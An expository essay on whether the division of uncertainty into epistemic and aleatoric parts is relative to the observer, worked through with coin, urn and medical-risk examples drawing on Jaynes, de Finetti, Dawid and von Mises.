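# Is the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty relative to the observer?

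## What the two kinds of uncertainty are, and what an observer is

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds, one they attribute to chance and one they attribute to missing knowledge. A standard example is a coin that has landed under somebody's hand. One person says the probability of heads is 50%, and another, who has peeked, says 100%. Neither has made a mistake. The outcome is already settled, so the 50% must describe the first person's situation. While the coin was still in the air, both people would have said 50%, and most statisticians would have attributed that same number to chance.

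The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a version of this in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). He deliberately asks for "your" probability rather than "the" probability. Once he has looked at the coin, most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat "50–50". Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin to show an audience that even their first "50–50" depended on trusting him.

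*Aleatoric uncertainty* is uncertainty attributed to chance, which remains even for someone who knows the relevant probabilities. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty attributed to missing knowledge, such as not knowing which probabilities apply. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word.

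Like most of their field, Hüllermeier and Waegeman then treat "epistemic" as another name for "reducible". This usually causes no problems, because uncertainty due to missing knowledge can usually be removed by finding out more. But the two properties are different. If someone drops the covered coin into the sea without looking at it, nobody will ever find out how it landed, yet the uncertainty is still due to missing knowledge.

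*Aleatoric* comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and *epistemic* from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a text for engineers. The distinction is about as old as the mathematics of probability. In the chapter *Duality* of *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Around that time, Pascal wrote to Fermat about two gambling problems, Huygens published the first textbook, John Graunt drew statistical inferences from London's mortality records, and the *Port Royal Logic* summarised Pascal's wager on the existence of God. In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, the psychologists Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both kinds of uncertainty in Pascal's work. Uncertainty about an interrupted dice game is aleatoric because the game could end differently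 each time the players resumed it, while uncertainty about God's existence is epistemic because God either exists or does not.

Hacking called probability "Janus-faced" for this reason, after the Roman god with two faces. Suárez's *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, drawing on Hacking, traces this double meaning back to before the mathematics of probability, when "probable" covered both the opinion of an authority and the evidence from signs in nature.

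Small children seem to act on the distinction too. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which four- to six-year-olds had to catch a coloured block by placing trays under coloured doors. Before the experimenter drew the block from the bag, most children hedged by putting a tray under each of two doors. After the draw, with the block still hidden, most put a tray under only one. They knew no more about the colour after the draw than before it. This is evidence about how people think, and it leaves open whether the distinction exists outside their thinking.

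A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A *frequency* is the share of cases in a group in which an event occurs. A *chance* is a probability held to be a fact about the world, whatever anyone believes. Bayesians build their statistics on credences, and frequentists build theirs on frequencies. Credence and chance can differ, as in an example from Laplace that Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* retells. Someone hands over a coin and says that it is biased, without saying which way. A reasonable credence in heads is 1/2, but the chance of heads, if there is such a thing, cannot be 1/2.

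### Splitting the uncertainty about one coin

To simplify the calculations, we can assume that Laplace's coin is one of only two types. One type lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. The type of coin is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity on which outcomes depend. We call the type Z and the result of the toss Y.

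*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair toss has 1 bit. A toss that comes up heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. *Mutual information*, written I(Z; Y), is the average fall in entropy about one quantity from learning another. Here that means how much less uncertain the toss becomes, on average, when someone reveals the sort of coin. The standard decomposition just rearranges this definition:

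H(Y) = E[H(Y | Z)] + I(Z; Y)

E is an average over the possible values of Z, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is. The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers call the first term on the right aleatoric, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the observer knew Z. They call the mutual information epistemic, which is the uncertainty due to not knowing Z. All the probabilities are the observer's own, given the data it already has.

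For the two-sort coin, the observer's overall probability of heads is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the observer learned which sort the coin was, 0.469 bits would remain in either case. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits, and the epistemic part is the other 0.531.

Variance gives a second version of the same idea, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use for physics:

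Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The aleatoric term is the variance of either sort of coin, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The expected result is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the coin. Both values are 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the epistemic term is 0.4² = 0.16.

So chance accounts for 47% of the uncertainty by entropy and 36% by variance. Both measures have a principled basis, because each fits a different kind of decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines an agent's uncertainty as the loss it expects from the best action given its beliefs. This is variance when the agent must give a single number and its loss is the squared error, and entropy when it must give a whole distribution and its loss is logarithmic. Two people with identical beliefs may therefore attribute different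 proportions of their uncertainty to chance, because they face different losses.

A prediction of 50% is not enough to determine how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. Each observer in the table below gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, so each has the same total uncertainty, which is 1 bit measured as entropy or 0.25 measured as variance.

| What the observer thinks of the coin | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric (variance) | Epistemic (variance) |
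|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Its probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Its probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extremes with a medical comparison. Several doctors may all tell a patient that they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict one another. The average opinion can be the same in both cases, but the patient would probably respond differently.

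Apart from the faults critics find in it as a measure, the formula has the problem that somebody has to choose what Z is. Suppose the two-sort coin has been tossed and is covered by a hand. If Z is still the sort of coin, the formula gives 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, exactly as before the toss. If Z is the face that is up, the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. Both calculations are correct, and much of the disagreement is over whether anything about the observer's situation makes one choice of Z the correct one.

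### What describes an observer

An *observer* here is an agent described by its information, its model class, its computing power and the data it can collect. It can be a person, a weather service or a learning algorithm.

Information is whatever the observer has already seen or been told. The two people with the covered coin need to differ only in this information. Information can also matter before the coin lands. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the face better than chance, so the aleatoric uncertainty would have become epistemic uncertainty.

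The model class is the set of hypotheses or functions that the observer is willing or able to consider. For example, an observer who only considers the hypothesis that a coin is fair will see fifty heads in a row, still give heads a 50% probability on the next toss, and attribute all of the uncertainty about that toss to chance.

Computing power is easy to overlook because textbooks usually assume that observers have an unlimited amount. Pseudorandom number generators are deterministic programs whose output passes tests of randomness, and Spiegelhalter lists them alongside roulette wheels and shuffled cards. A gambler who has the program and its starting number has, in one sense, all the information there is, but it is of little use if the gambler cannot run the program before betting closes.

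The last item is the data the observer could still obtain. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls a set of available plans for gathering observations an "acquisition class", and argues that calling an uncertainty reducible requires naming one. An observer who can keep tossing the two-sort coin will soon know which sort it is, but one who gets a single toss, or who can only toss other people's coins, will not.

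The observer's goals affect the units in which it measures its uncertainty, and so the proportions of the two kinds, but they do not determine what the observer does not know. For that reason, goals do not seem to belong on this list as a fifth item, despite the result about losses.

### Three claims about the split

People who argue over whether the split is "objective" may have any of three claims in mind.

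One claim is that the split is a fact about the world. On this view the coin has some chance of landing heads, and the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows that chance is aleatoric for everybody. Only the epistemic part can vary from person to person. The covered coin doesn't refute this view by itself, because someone who believes in chances can agree that the person who peeked had less epistemic uncertainty than the one who didn't. The most promising cases for the claim come from physics. Haußmann and colleagues treat a die roll as aleatoric only relative to coarse models that leave out the microscopic details, but they hold that in standard quantum mechanics the randomness of radioactive decay is a matter of physical law and no richer model class can remove it.

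Another is that the split is *observer-relative*, meaning that it has a definite answer only once someone specifies an observer. Velocity works this way. A passenger sitting on a train has a velocity of zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 km/h relative to the platform. Her velocity has no definite value until someone names a frame of reference, but after that the value is objective. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take roughly this position when they call the two kinds of uncertainty context-dependent. An example from Heiss and colleagues illustrates it. If a model predicts whether a house will sell within a month from only the price and floor area, the outcomes appear noisy, because some houses that look identical to the model sell in that time and others don't. Adding the location removes much of this apparent noise.

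Even if the split is relative to the observer, there might be some uncertainty, such as quantum randomness, that every possible observer has to classify as aleatoric. Similarly, velocities generally depend on the reference frame, but the speed of light is the same in every frame.

The remaining claim is that the split is a free choice. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the line between the two kinds as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining" and says that the world itself does not contain it. But the line could be absent from the world itself without being a decision. A passenger's velocity, for example, depends on what it is measured against, and still nobody decides it. The analyst of house sales decides only which observer to describe, the one that knows the location or the one that does not. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen,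 2009) calls an uncertainty aleatory when the modeler does not foresee a way to reduce it. That does not make the split a free choice, though it is easy to read that way, because what a modeler can foresee depends on the modeler's data and methods, not on the modeler's preferences.

Some of the apparent freedom in how to draw the split comes from not saying who the observer is. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes two schools that disagree about what happens when someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. One school calls all the leftover error aleatoric, since no straight line can remove it. The other says that a better class of functions would remove some of the error, so that part was never aleatoric. The first school seems to be right about an observer who can only fit straight lines, and the second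 about an observer who can also fit curves.

That reply does not remove the problem with Z. If two analysts could share all four items of the description and still pick different latent variables, the free-choice claim would become more plausible. How much more depends on whether the choice of variable affects any prediction, and with repeated tosses it does. The observer who is certain that the coin is fair and the observer with the two-sort coin both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but they disagree about whether the next two tosses will match. The first gives a match a 50% chance, and the second gives it 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Neither can adopt the other's split without changing their bets. This check is not available for a single coin under a hand, because one toss has nothing to match, so the free-choice claim is hardest to dismiss for one-off events like this.

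## Probability as an agent's knowledge

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that the probability of heads describes what somebody knows, whether the coin is still in the air or already under a hand. In his view, people who call the toss "random" mistake their own ignorance for a property of the coin, an error he named the *mind projection fallacy*. If he was right, all uncertainty would seem to be epistemic. Yet Bayesians who deny that chance exists still distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who denied chance as firmly as Jaynes did, proved a theorem that explains how they can.

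### The mind projection fallacy

In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), Jaynes compared the fallacy to watching a film. The objects that seem to move across the screen exist only as marks on a strip of film in the projector. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he distinguished two forms of it. People may mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or take their ignorance of a cause as a sign that nature is indeterminate. His main example of the second form was quantum theory, but he thought ordinary statistics was full of the fallacy too. Statisticians speak of "random variables" and "stochastic processes" as if randomness were a property like mass, and some design tests for it.

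Jaynes thought such a test was as impossible as a test for ugliness. An experimenter can report only that nobody has found a cause. He pointed out that one could write a hundred deterministic programs that use a complicated rule to calculate the time of each event from the times of earlier ones, yet still produce the frequencies that statisticians expect of independent events. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more data, and might well announce that there was no rule.

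Jaynes also told a story about the mathematician Mark Kac. Boltzmann's equation for gases requires a probability distribution in which one particle's position carries no information about the other particles. Kac wondered why nature should prepare such a peculiar distribution at time zero, and he thought Jaynes was joking when he replied that nature prepares states, not distributions.

One of his calculations bears on the split. Suppose that calls reach a switchboard independently, at a known average rate of 10 an hour. The number of calls in the first of two hours then has a variance of 10. Anyone who knows the rate knows the relevant probabilities, so by the usual definition all of that variance is aleatoric. Now suppose somebody learns from a meter that 20 calls came in over the two hours. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have come in either hour, so the variance of the first hour's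 count is now 20 × ½ × ½ = 5, whatever the rate.

The calls in the second hour did not influence the calls in the first, but learning the total halved the uncertainty that someone who knew the rate would have attributed to chance. Jaynes concluded that logical dependence differs from physical dependence. For example, the sound of rain on a window is good evidence of clouds, although it does not produce them.

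Jaynes thought physicists made trouble for themselves by confusing the two. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* he considers a sugar molecule in water, which the surrounding molecules are as likely to knock to the left as to the right. The equations of motion therefore give it an average drift of zero, yet sugar spreads out. To explain this, Jaynes asks where the molecule probably came from. There used to be more sugar on the concentrated side, so it more likely came from there, and Bayes' theorem turns this into Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion.

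Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, popularised the argument in his essay *Probability is in the Mind*. His main example is Laplace's coin, which is biased in an unknown direction. In Yudkowsky's version, he has already tossed the coin and covered it. His frequentist refuses to give heads a probability of 0.5, since that is the one value the coin's bias cannot have. His Bayesian gives 0.5 because the number describes the Bayesian's information. Yudkowsky then imagines a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics, which watches an automatic coin-flipper and predicts the result with 90% accuracy. People standing beside it would still say 50%, and he denies that either number is the coin's real probability.

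The same essay also illustrates this with a card puzzle. Someone draws two cards from a pack containing only the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If she says she has at least one ace, five of the six possible hands remain, and only one of them has two aces, so the probability that she has both aces is 1/5. If she says she has the ace of spades, three hands remain and the probability is 1/3. She could be holding the same two cards in both cases, so neither number can be a property of the cards.

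These examples show that some probabilities describe only somebody's information, but, as a commenter on *Probability is in the Mind* objected, they do not show that all probabilities do. Someone who believes in chance can hold that Yudkowsky's coin had, for example, a 0.8 chance of landing heads, and that 0.5 is a reasonable credence for people who do not know this. Jaynes's claim that no experiment could prove the absence of a cause is a stronger argument, but no experiment could prove that every event has a cause either. He established only that being unable to predict something is poor evidence that it is a matter of chance.

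### Whether the same information dictates the same probability

De Finetti's best-known saying is "Probability does not exist". Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, explains it as the view that probability reflects a person's beliefs about reality and is not a property of reality. In a 1974 preface, quoted in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti said that we reason with probabilities only because we are uncertain about something. It did not matter to him whether the uncertainty was about the future, a forgotten past event, or the result of a calculation nobody had bothered to do.

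Jaynes could have accepted most of this, but the two men disagreed about how much freedom an agent has in assigning probabilities once its information is fixed. Jaynes was an "objective Bayesian", in the terms of the blog post *Dawid on probabilities* (2006): he held that for any given background knowledge there is one correct degree of belief. He appealed to arguments by George Pólya and Richard Cox that a few requirements of rationality and consistency determine Bayesian inference uniquely. Those arguments are strongest for the rules by which an agent combines and updates probabilities. It is not obvious that they also determine which probabilities the agent should start with.

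De Finetti required only *coherence*, which roughly means not holding probabilities that guarantee a loss. The statistician Philip Dawid, in his lecture *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (2018), gives an example in which the penalty is the squared error of each forecast. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to an event and 0.4 to its not happening. The total penalty is 0.20 if the event happens and 1.00 if it does not. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 would have had lower penalties in both cases, 0.18 and 0.98. Those forecasts are coherent, but so are 0.6 and 0.4, and coherence alone is no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

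A subjective probability still depends on evidence. Dawid quotes de Finetti as dividing every evaluation of probability into an objective component, the known evidence, and a subjective one, the person's opinion about unknown facts given that evidence. If de Finetti was right, a full description of an observer must include not only its information, model class, computing power and available data but also its *prior*, the weights it gave to its hypotheses before it saw the data. For Jaynes, the prior follows from the information, so it does not have to be specified separately.

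### De Finetti's theorem

An agent finds a sequence *exchangeable* if the order of the results makes no difference to the probability it gives them. If it finds three coin tosses exchangeable, for example, it must give heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads the same probability. Bernardo and Smith's (2000) standard example, in *Modelling*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian theory, is a drawing pin thrown repeatedly under the same conditions. Observers may disagree about how often it will land point up, but most would agree that the order does not matter.

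Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. An agent who regarded them as independent could throw the pin a thousand times and learn nothing about the next throw. An agent who merely finds them exchangeable can learn from the results, and the theorem describes how. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, gave the classic account of this approach, and he had published the theorem for two-valued outcomes in 1930. For an infinite exchangeable sequence of tosses, there is a distribution F such that, for every n,

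P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʳ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ)

Here each x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, n is the number of tosses, and r is the number of heads among them. P is the probability the agent gives to that exact series of results. θ (theta) is a possible bias, a number between 0 and 1, and θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ is the probability that independent tosses of a coin with that bias would produce the series. F is a distribution over the possible biases, and the integral averages that probability over them, weighted by F.

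If the agent considers the order of the tosses irrelevant, its predictions will be exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed bias but is unsure what it is, even if the agent does not believe in biases. In terms of tosses, the bias is the proportion of heads in the whole infinite sequence, and F describes the agent's beliefs about that proportion.

The proof that Bernardo and Smith present starts with the case where the agent has learned that a run of N tosses contained R heads. Since order is irrelevant, every arrangement of those heads is equally likely, and the first ten tosses are like ten balls drawn without replacement from a bag of N balls, R of them marked "heads". If N is very large, removing ten balls hardly changes the proportion marked "heads", so the draws are almost independent, each with probability R/N of heads. The agent does not in fact know R/N, so its prediction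 is an average over the possible values. As N grows without limit, R/N becomes θ and the approximation becomes exact.

This lets a Bayesian who denies that chances exist keep both halves of the split. The aleatoric part is what would remain uncertain about one toss if the agent knew the proportion of heads in the whole sequence, and the epistemic part is due to not knowing that proportion. Neither definition involves a chance. The theorem also helps with choosing the latent variable Z, because the agent's own judgement that order is irrelevant determines one.

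### Seven heads in ten tosses

An agent with a uniform prior considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its variance for the first toss is 0.250, of which 0.167 is aleatoric and 0.083 is epistemic, as in the earlier table.

The agent then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 8/12, or about 0.667. The total variance is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222. Of this, 0.017 is epistemic, which is the variance of the agent's beliefs about the bias, and the other 0.205 is aleatoric. The epistemic part has fallen by about four fifths, while the aleatoric part has risen from 0.167. It rose because the agent had thought the coin might nearly always land the same way up, and seeing both faces several times made that unlikely.

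These figures can be checked without referring to the coin's bias. For exchangeable tosses, the epistemic variance equals the covariance between two future tosses, which is the probability that both are heads minus the square of the probability that a single toss is. After 7 heads in 10, the agent gives two more heads a probability of 8/12 × 9/13 = 0.4615. Subtracting (8/12)² = 0.4444 leaves 0.017. The epistemic part therefore measures how much the agent expects the tosses to resemble one another, and it can be calculated from the agent's bets on pairs of tosses. The entropy version of the split is harder to recover from such bets, because it depends on predictions about longer runs.

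We can also use the uniform prior to test Jaynes's claim that information dictates probability. Poirier lists two other priors for someone with no information about θ, one proposed by Harold Jeffreys and the other by J. B. S. Haldane. Jeffreys's gives more weight than the uniform prior to biases near 0 and 1. Haldane's is a limiting case, with practically all the weight at the two ends. All three priors give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, but they divide the uncertainty differently between epistemic and aleatoric.

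| Prior | Aleatoric, before any tosses | Epistemic, before any tosses | Probability of heads after 7 in 10 | Aleatoric, after | Epistemic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| Jeffreys | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.682 | 0.199 | 0.018 |
| Haldane | 0 | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.191 | 0.019 |

Before any tosses, an "uninformed" observer might attribute a third, half or all of its uncertainty to missing knowledge, depending on its prior. A follower of Jaynes could reply that the priors describe different states of information, and that someone who is sure the coin can land either way up knows more than someone who is not. Even so, it is hard to say which state "I know nothing about this coin" describes. De Finetti's position seems easier to defend here. On either view, ten tosses remove most of the disagreement about how much of the uncertainty comes from missing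 knowledge.

### An urn with no hidden bias

Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, looks at it, and returns it with another ball of the same colour. After 7 reds in 10 draws, the urn contains 8 red balls and 4 black ones, so the probability of red on the next draw is 8/12. The agent with the uniform prior made the same prediction about the coin, and the two predictions agree after any other series of results.

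The draws are exchangeable even though each draw changes the urn. The probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of red, black, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red has the same probability. By the theorem, someone watching the draws has to predict as if the urn had a fixed bias. In each run, the proportion of reds eventually settles at a value that differs from run to run and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

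But the urn had no hidden bias at the start, and anyone could look inside and see one ball of each colour. Someone who believes in chance would say that the first draw has a known chance of ½, so its whole variance of 0.250 is aleatoric. With the long-run proportion as Z, the formula still gives an epistemic part of 0.083. The coin's bias exists before the first toss and influences it, whereas the urn's long-run proportion is influenced by the first draw.

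De Finetti could accept the formula's answer, since for him the split only described predictions about the draws, which are the same for the urn and the coin. Jaynes had already shown with his counts that information about something later can reduce uncertainty about something earlier. Even so, calling the 0.083 "missing knowledge" is strained when the missing fact does not exist yet. An observer who can weigh the coin or look into the urn, besides seeing the draws, can tell the two apart, so the split must depend partly on what data the observer can collect.

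Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, gives an example in which the same toss belongs to two sequences. A mint supplies any number of coins, each of which can be tossed any number of times. Suppose the observer knows that half of the coins land heads with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The first toss then has a variance of 0.25. If the observer keeps tossing the first coin, the tosses are correlated, and 0.16 of that variance is epistemic. If it takes a new coin for each toss, the tosses are independent and all of the variance is aleatoric.

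The toss is the same event in both cases. Dawid uses the example to argue against the belief that each toss has one true physical tendency to land heads, since the first coin's own frequency and the frequency for the whole mint both seem to qualify. The example is less troubling for the question about observers, because an observer who can toss the same coin again has access to data that the other observer does not.

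### When another agent sees a pattern

Suppose the first ten tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. An agent who treats the tosses as exchangeable and starts with a uniform prior uses only the count, 5 heads in 10. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the eleventh toss and divides that toss's variance of 0.250 into 0.231 aleatoric and 0.019 epistemic.

A second agent suspects that odd and even tosses may differ. Bernardo and Smith describe a similar case, in which someone throws a metal pin on the odd turns and a plastic-coated one on the even turns. This agent treats the odd tosses as exchangeable with one another, and the even tosses likewise, but not the whole series. It has seen 5 heads in 5 odd tosses, so if it has a separate uniform prior for each group, it gives heads a probability of 6/7 on the eleventh toss. The total variance of its prediction is 0.122,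 of which 0.107 is aleatoric and 0.015 epistemic.

So the first agent attributes more than twice as much variance to chance as the second does. If the pattern continues, the gap will grow as the first agent's aleatoric part approaches 0.250 and the second's approaches zero. The first agent can never discover its mistake by its own methods, because it gives the alternating series the same probability as any other arrangement of five heads and five tails. If it had given any weight to the possibility that the coin alternates, it would not have judged the tosses exchangeable.

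Others can discover the mistake. The overall frequency of heads agrees with the first agent's forecasts, but Dawid proposes also checking forecasts on parts of the sequence, if a computable rule selects each toss using only earlier results. On the odd tosses, the first agent forecasts about 0.5, but the coin always lands heads. The aleatoric part of the agent's uncertainty was right given its assumptions, but those assumptions were bad.

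This matters because an agent can easily judge tosses exchangeable out of ignorance. Poirier quotes a textbook's remark that the less we know about a problem, the more confidently we can claim exchangeability. Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, accept that exchangeability is a weak assumption if it means only that the agent has the same evidence about every toss, but argue that it becomes stronger when combined with standard expected utility theory. An agent that averages over fixed biases makes no distinction between having no evidence that the tosses differ and having evidence that they are alike. It may therefore attribute to chance some variation that it never thought to look for.

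### Sequences that end

The theorem is about infinite sequences, but real sequences of tosses are finite, and for short ones its conclusion can fail completely. Take two tosses of which exactly one will be heads, with both orders equally likely. The tosses are exchangeable, but no mixture of biases produces them. As Bernardo and Smith explain, F would have to put all its probability on a bias of 0 to rule out two heads, and also put all of it on a bias of 1 to rule out two tails. The covariance check also fails, because it gives an epistemic variance of −0.25, and a variance cannot be negative.

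The failure matters little when the tosses are a small part of a long exchangeable series. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, shows that if k tosses come from a series of n, the distance between the agent's probabilities and the nearest mixture of biases is at most 4k/n. For 10 tosses from a series of 10,000, that mixture gives every event a probability within 0.004 of the agent's.

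In a finite series, however, the number of heads in the whole series replaces the bias, and someone who knows that number becomes less uncertain as the series runs out. After seeing every toss but one, they know the last result for certain. A fixed aleatoric remainder, which further tossing would not reduce, is an idealisation that works well when many tosses are still to come.

### Why agents who share the judgement converge

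Dawid answered in his 1982 paper *Intersubjective Statistical Models* that people who share judgements of symmetry also share part of their model. Bernardo and Smith adopt this answer in their chapter. If several Bayesians all judge the tosses exchangeable, they must all use the same expression, θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, for the probability of a series given the bias θ. Dawid called this shared part *intersubjective*. They can disagree only about the prior over the biases, which is subjective.

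This gives the aleatoric part a status somewhere between fact and opinion. Members of the group may disagree about how much of their present uncertainty is aleatoric, as the three priors in the table show. But they agree on how uncertain they would be if they learned the bias, since the variance is θ(1 − θ) for each possible θ. Bernardo and Smith go further and see no real role for objectivity, except perhaps as a convenient and rather dangerous shorthand for this kind of agreement.

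The agents agree more closely as data come in. Each multiplies its own prior by the same expression, which peaks at the observed proportion of heads and narrows with every toss. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, all three priors in the table lead to a probability of heads on the next toss between 0.699 and 0.701. For each agent, about 0.0002 of the total variance of 0.21 is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric.

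Agents who share the symmetry judgement may still not converge. Someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair also finds the tosses exchangeable, but still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after those 1,000 tosses. Results by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Dawid relies on, guarantee that agents' predictions will merge if they agreed from the start about which events have probability zero. The believer in the fair coin and the agent with the uniform prior don't meet this condition, because the first is certain that the proportion of heads will approach exactly ½ and the second gives that a probability of zero.

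Dawid later found that forecasts can converge even if the agents don't share a symmetry judgement. If two computable forecasting methods both pass all his checks on selected parts of an actual infinite sequence, their forecasts for that sequence must approach each other. He argues that these forecasts would be objective only relative to the available information. Forecasters who can also use the temperature, for example, may converge on different probabilities from those who cannot. He considers this compatible with determinism, since forecasters with sufficiently detailed information might converge on only zeros and ones. He also showed that no computable procedure finds these probabilities for every sequence, so they may be out of reach in practice.

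All of this concerns what agents believe and how well they forecast. The theorem implies that an agent who judges the tosses exchangeable is certain that the proportion of heads will converge, but Dawid stresses that this certainty is the agent's, and that an actual coin may behave differently.

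## Probability as a fact about the world

Frequentists start with what the coin does. The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed his theory from 1919, defined the probability of heads as a property of an endless sequence of tosses. If f_N is the proportion of heads in the first N tosses, the sequence must meet two conditions:

1. As N grows without limit, f_N approaches a fixed number p.
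2. The proportion approaches the same p in any endless subsequence that a gambler could pick out by a rule, if the rule decides whether to include each toss using only its position and the results of earlier tosses.

Von Mises called such a sequence a *collective*, and p the probability of heads in it. A coin that alternated forever, like the one in the previous section, would meet the first condition with p = ½ but fail the second. The second condition rules out gambling systems, so a gambler cannot win more often by choosing which tosses to bet on.

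Critics objected that for any sequence, some list of positions contains only heads. If following that list counts as a rule, only trivial collectives exist. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only rules that a computer could follow. This leaves plenty of collectives, but the definition of randomness now includes an assumption about what gamblers can calculate.

Once a frequentist has chosen a collective, aleatoric uncertainty is the variation within it and epistemic uncertainty is not knowing p. This split does not depend on anyone's beliefs. But on this view a single toss has no probability. Von Mises accepted this and thought it meaningless to speak of one person's probability of dying.

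### One patient in several groups

People ask about single cases anyway. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Suppose that Sam has a heart condition, smokes and exercises regularly, and that his hospital has records of 1,000 earlier patients with the same condition. The figures here are invented.

| Group that Sam belongs to | Patients | Died within a year | Frequency |
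|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the condition | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Smokers | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| People who exercise | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Smokers who exercise | 50 | 12 | 24% |

All four frequencies are correct, and Sam is in all four groups. A *reference class* is the group in which someone counts a frequency, and the *reference class problem* is that the frequencies alone don't determine which group Sam's doctor should use. The choice of group also affects the split. A doctor who treats the 1,000 patients as one group attributes the whole variance of 0.160 to chance. Another doctor knows that smoking and exercise matter but has not yet asked Sam about either. She attributes 0.143 to chance and 0.017 to not knowing which kind of patient he is.

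Using the narrowest group makes the frequency unreliable, because even the 24% depends on only 50 people. If three of them also share Sam's age and blood pressure, one death more or less changes the frequency in that smaller group by 33 percentage points. Narrowing further eventually leaves only Sam, whose frequency will be 0 or 1. Dawid sees no clear reason why the frequencies should settle at a stable "deep" risk before then, and evidence would be hard to collect because the groups keep shrinking.

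He also gives the real case of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% and that the risk differs for each woman. The figure seems to have come from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That is a frequency in a group of carriers, most of whom differ from Jolie in ways that may affect their risk.

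Exchangeability does not remove the problem. In another of Dawid's examples, a teacher considers both students and examinations exchangeable and wants to know the risk that one student will fail Statistics. She could use that student's failure rate in other examinations or the other students' failure rate in Statistics. If she learned only one rate, she should adopt it as her credence. But the two will usually differ, and if she learned both, she would also need a model of how the student's ability and the examination's difficulty combine.

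The philosopher Alan Hájek generalised the complaint in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). Those who define probability by counting equally likely cases must choose how to divide the possibilities into cases. Two coin tosses, for example, have three possible outcomes if only the number of heads matters, and four if the order matters too. Those who define probability as the support that evidence gives a hypothesis must choose the evidence. Subjectivists can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent credence, but then Sam's doctor gets no guidance from their theory.

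Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view, there is one probability that Sam will die given that he smokes and another given that he smokes and exercises, but no further number that is simply the probability that he will die, so the question of which figure is real does not arise. The doctor still has to decide which one to act on, presumably based on what she knows about Sam.

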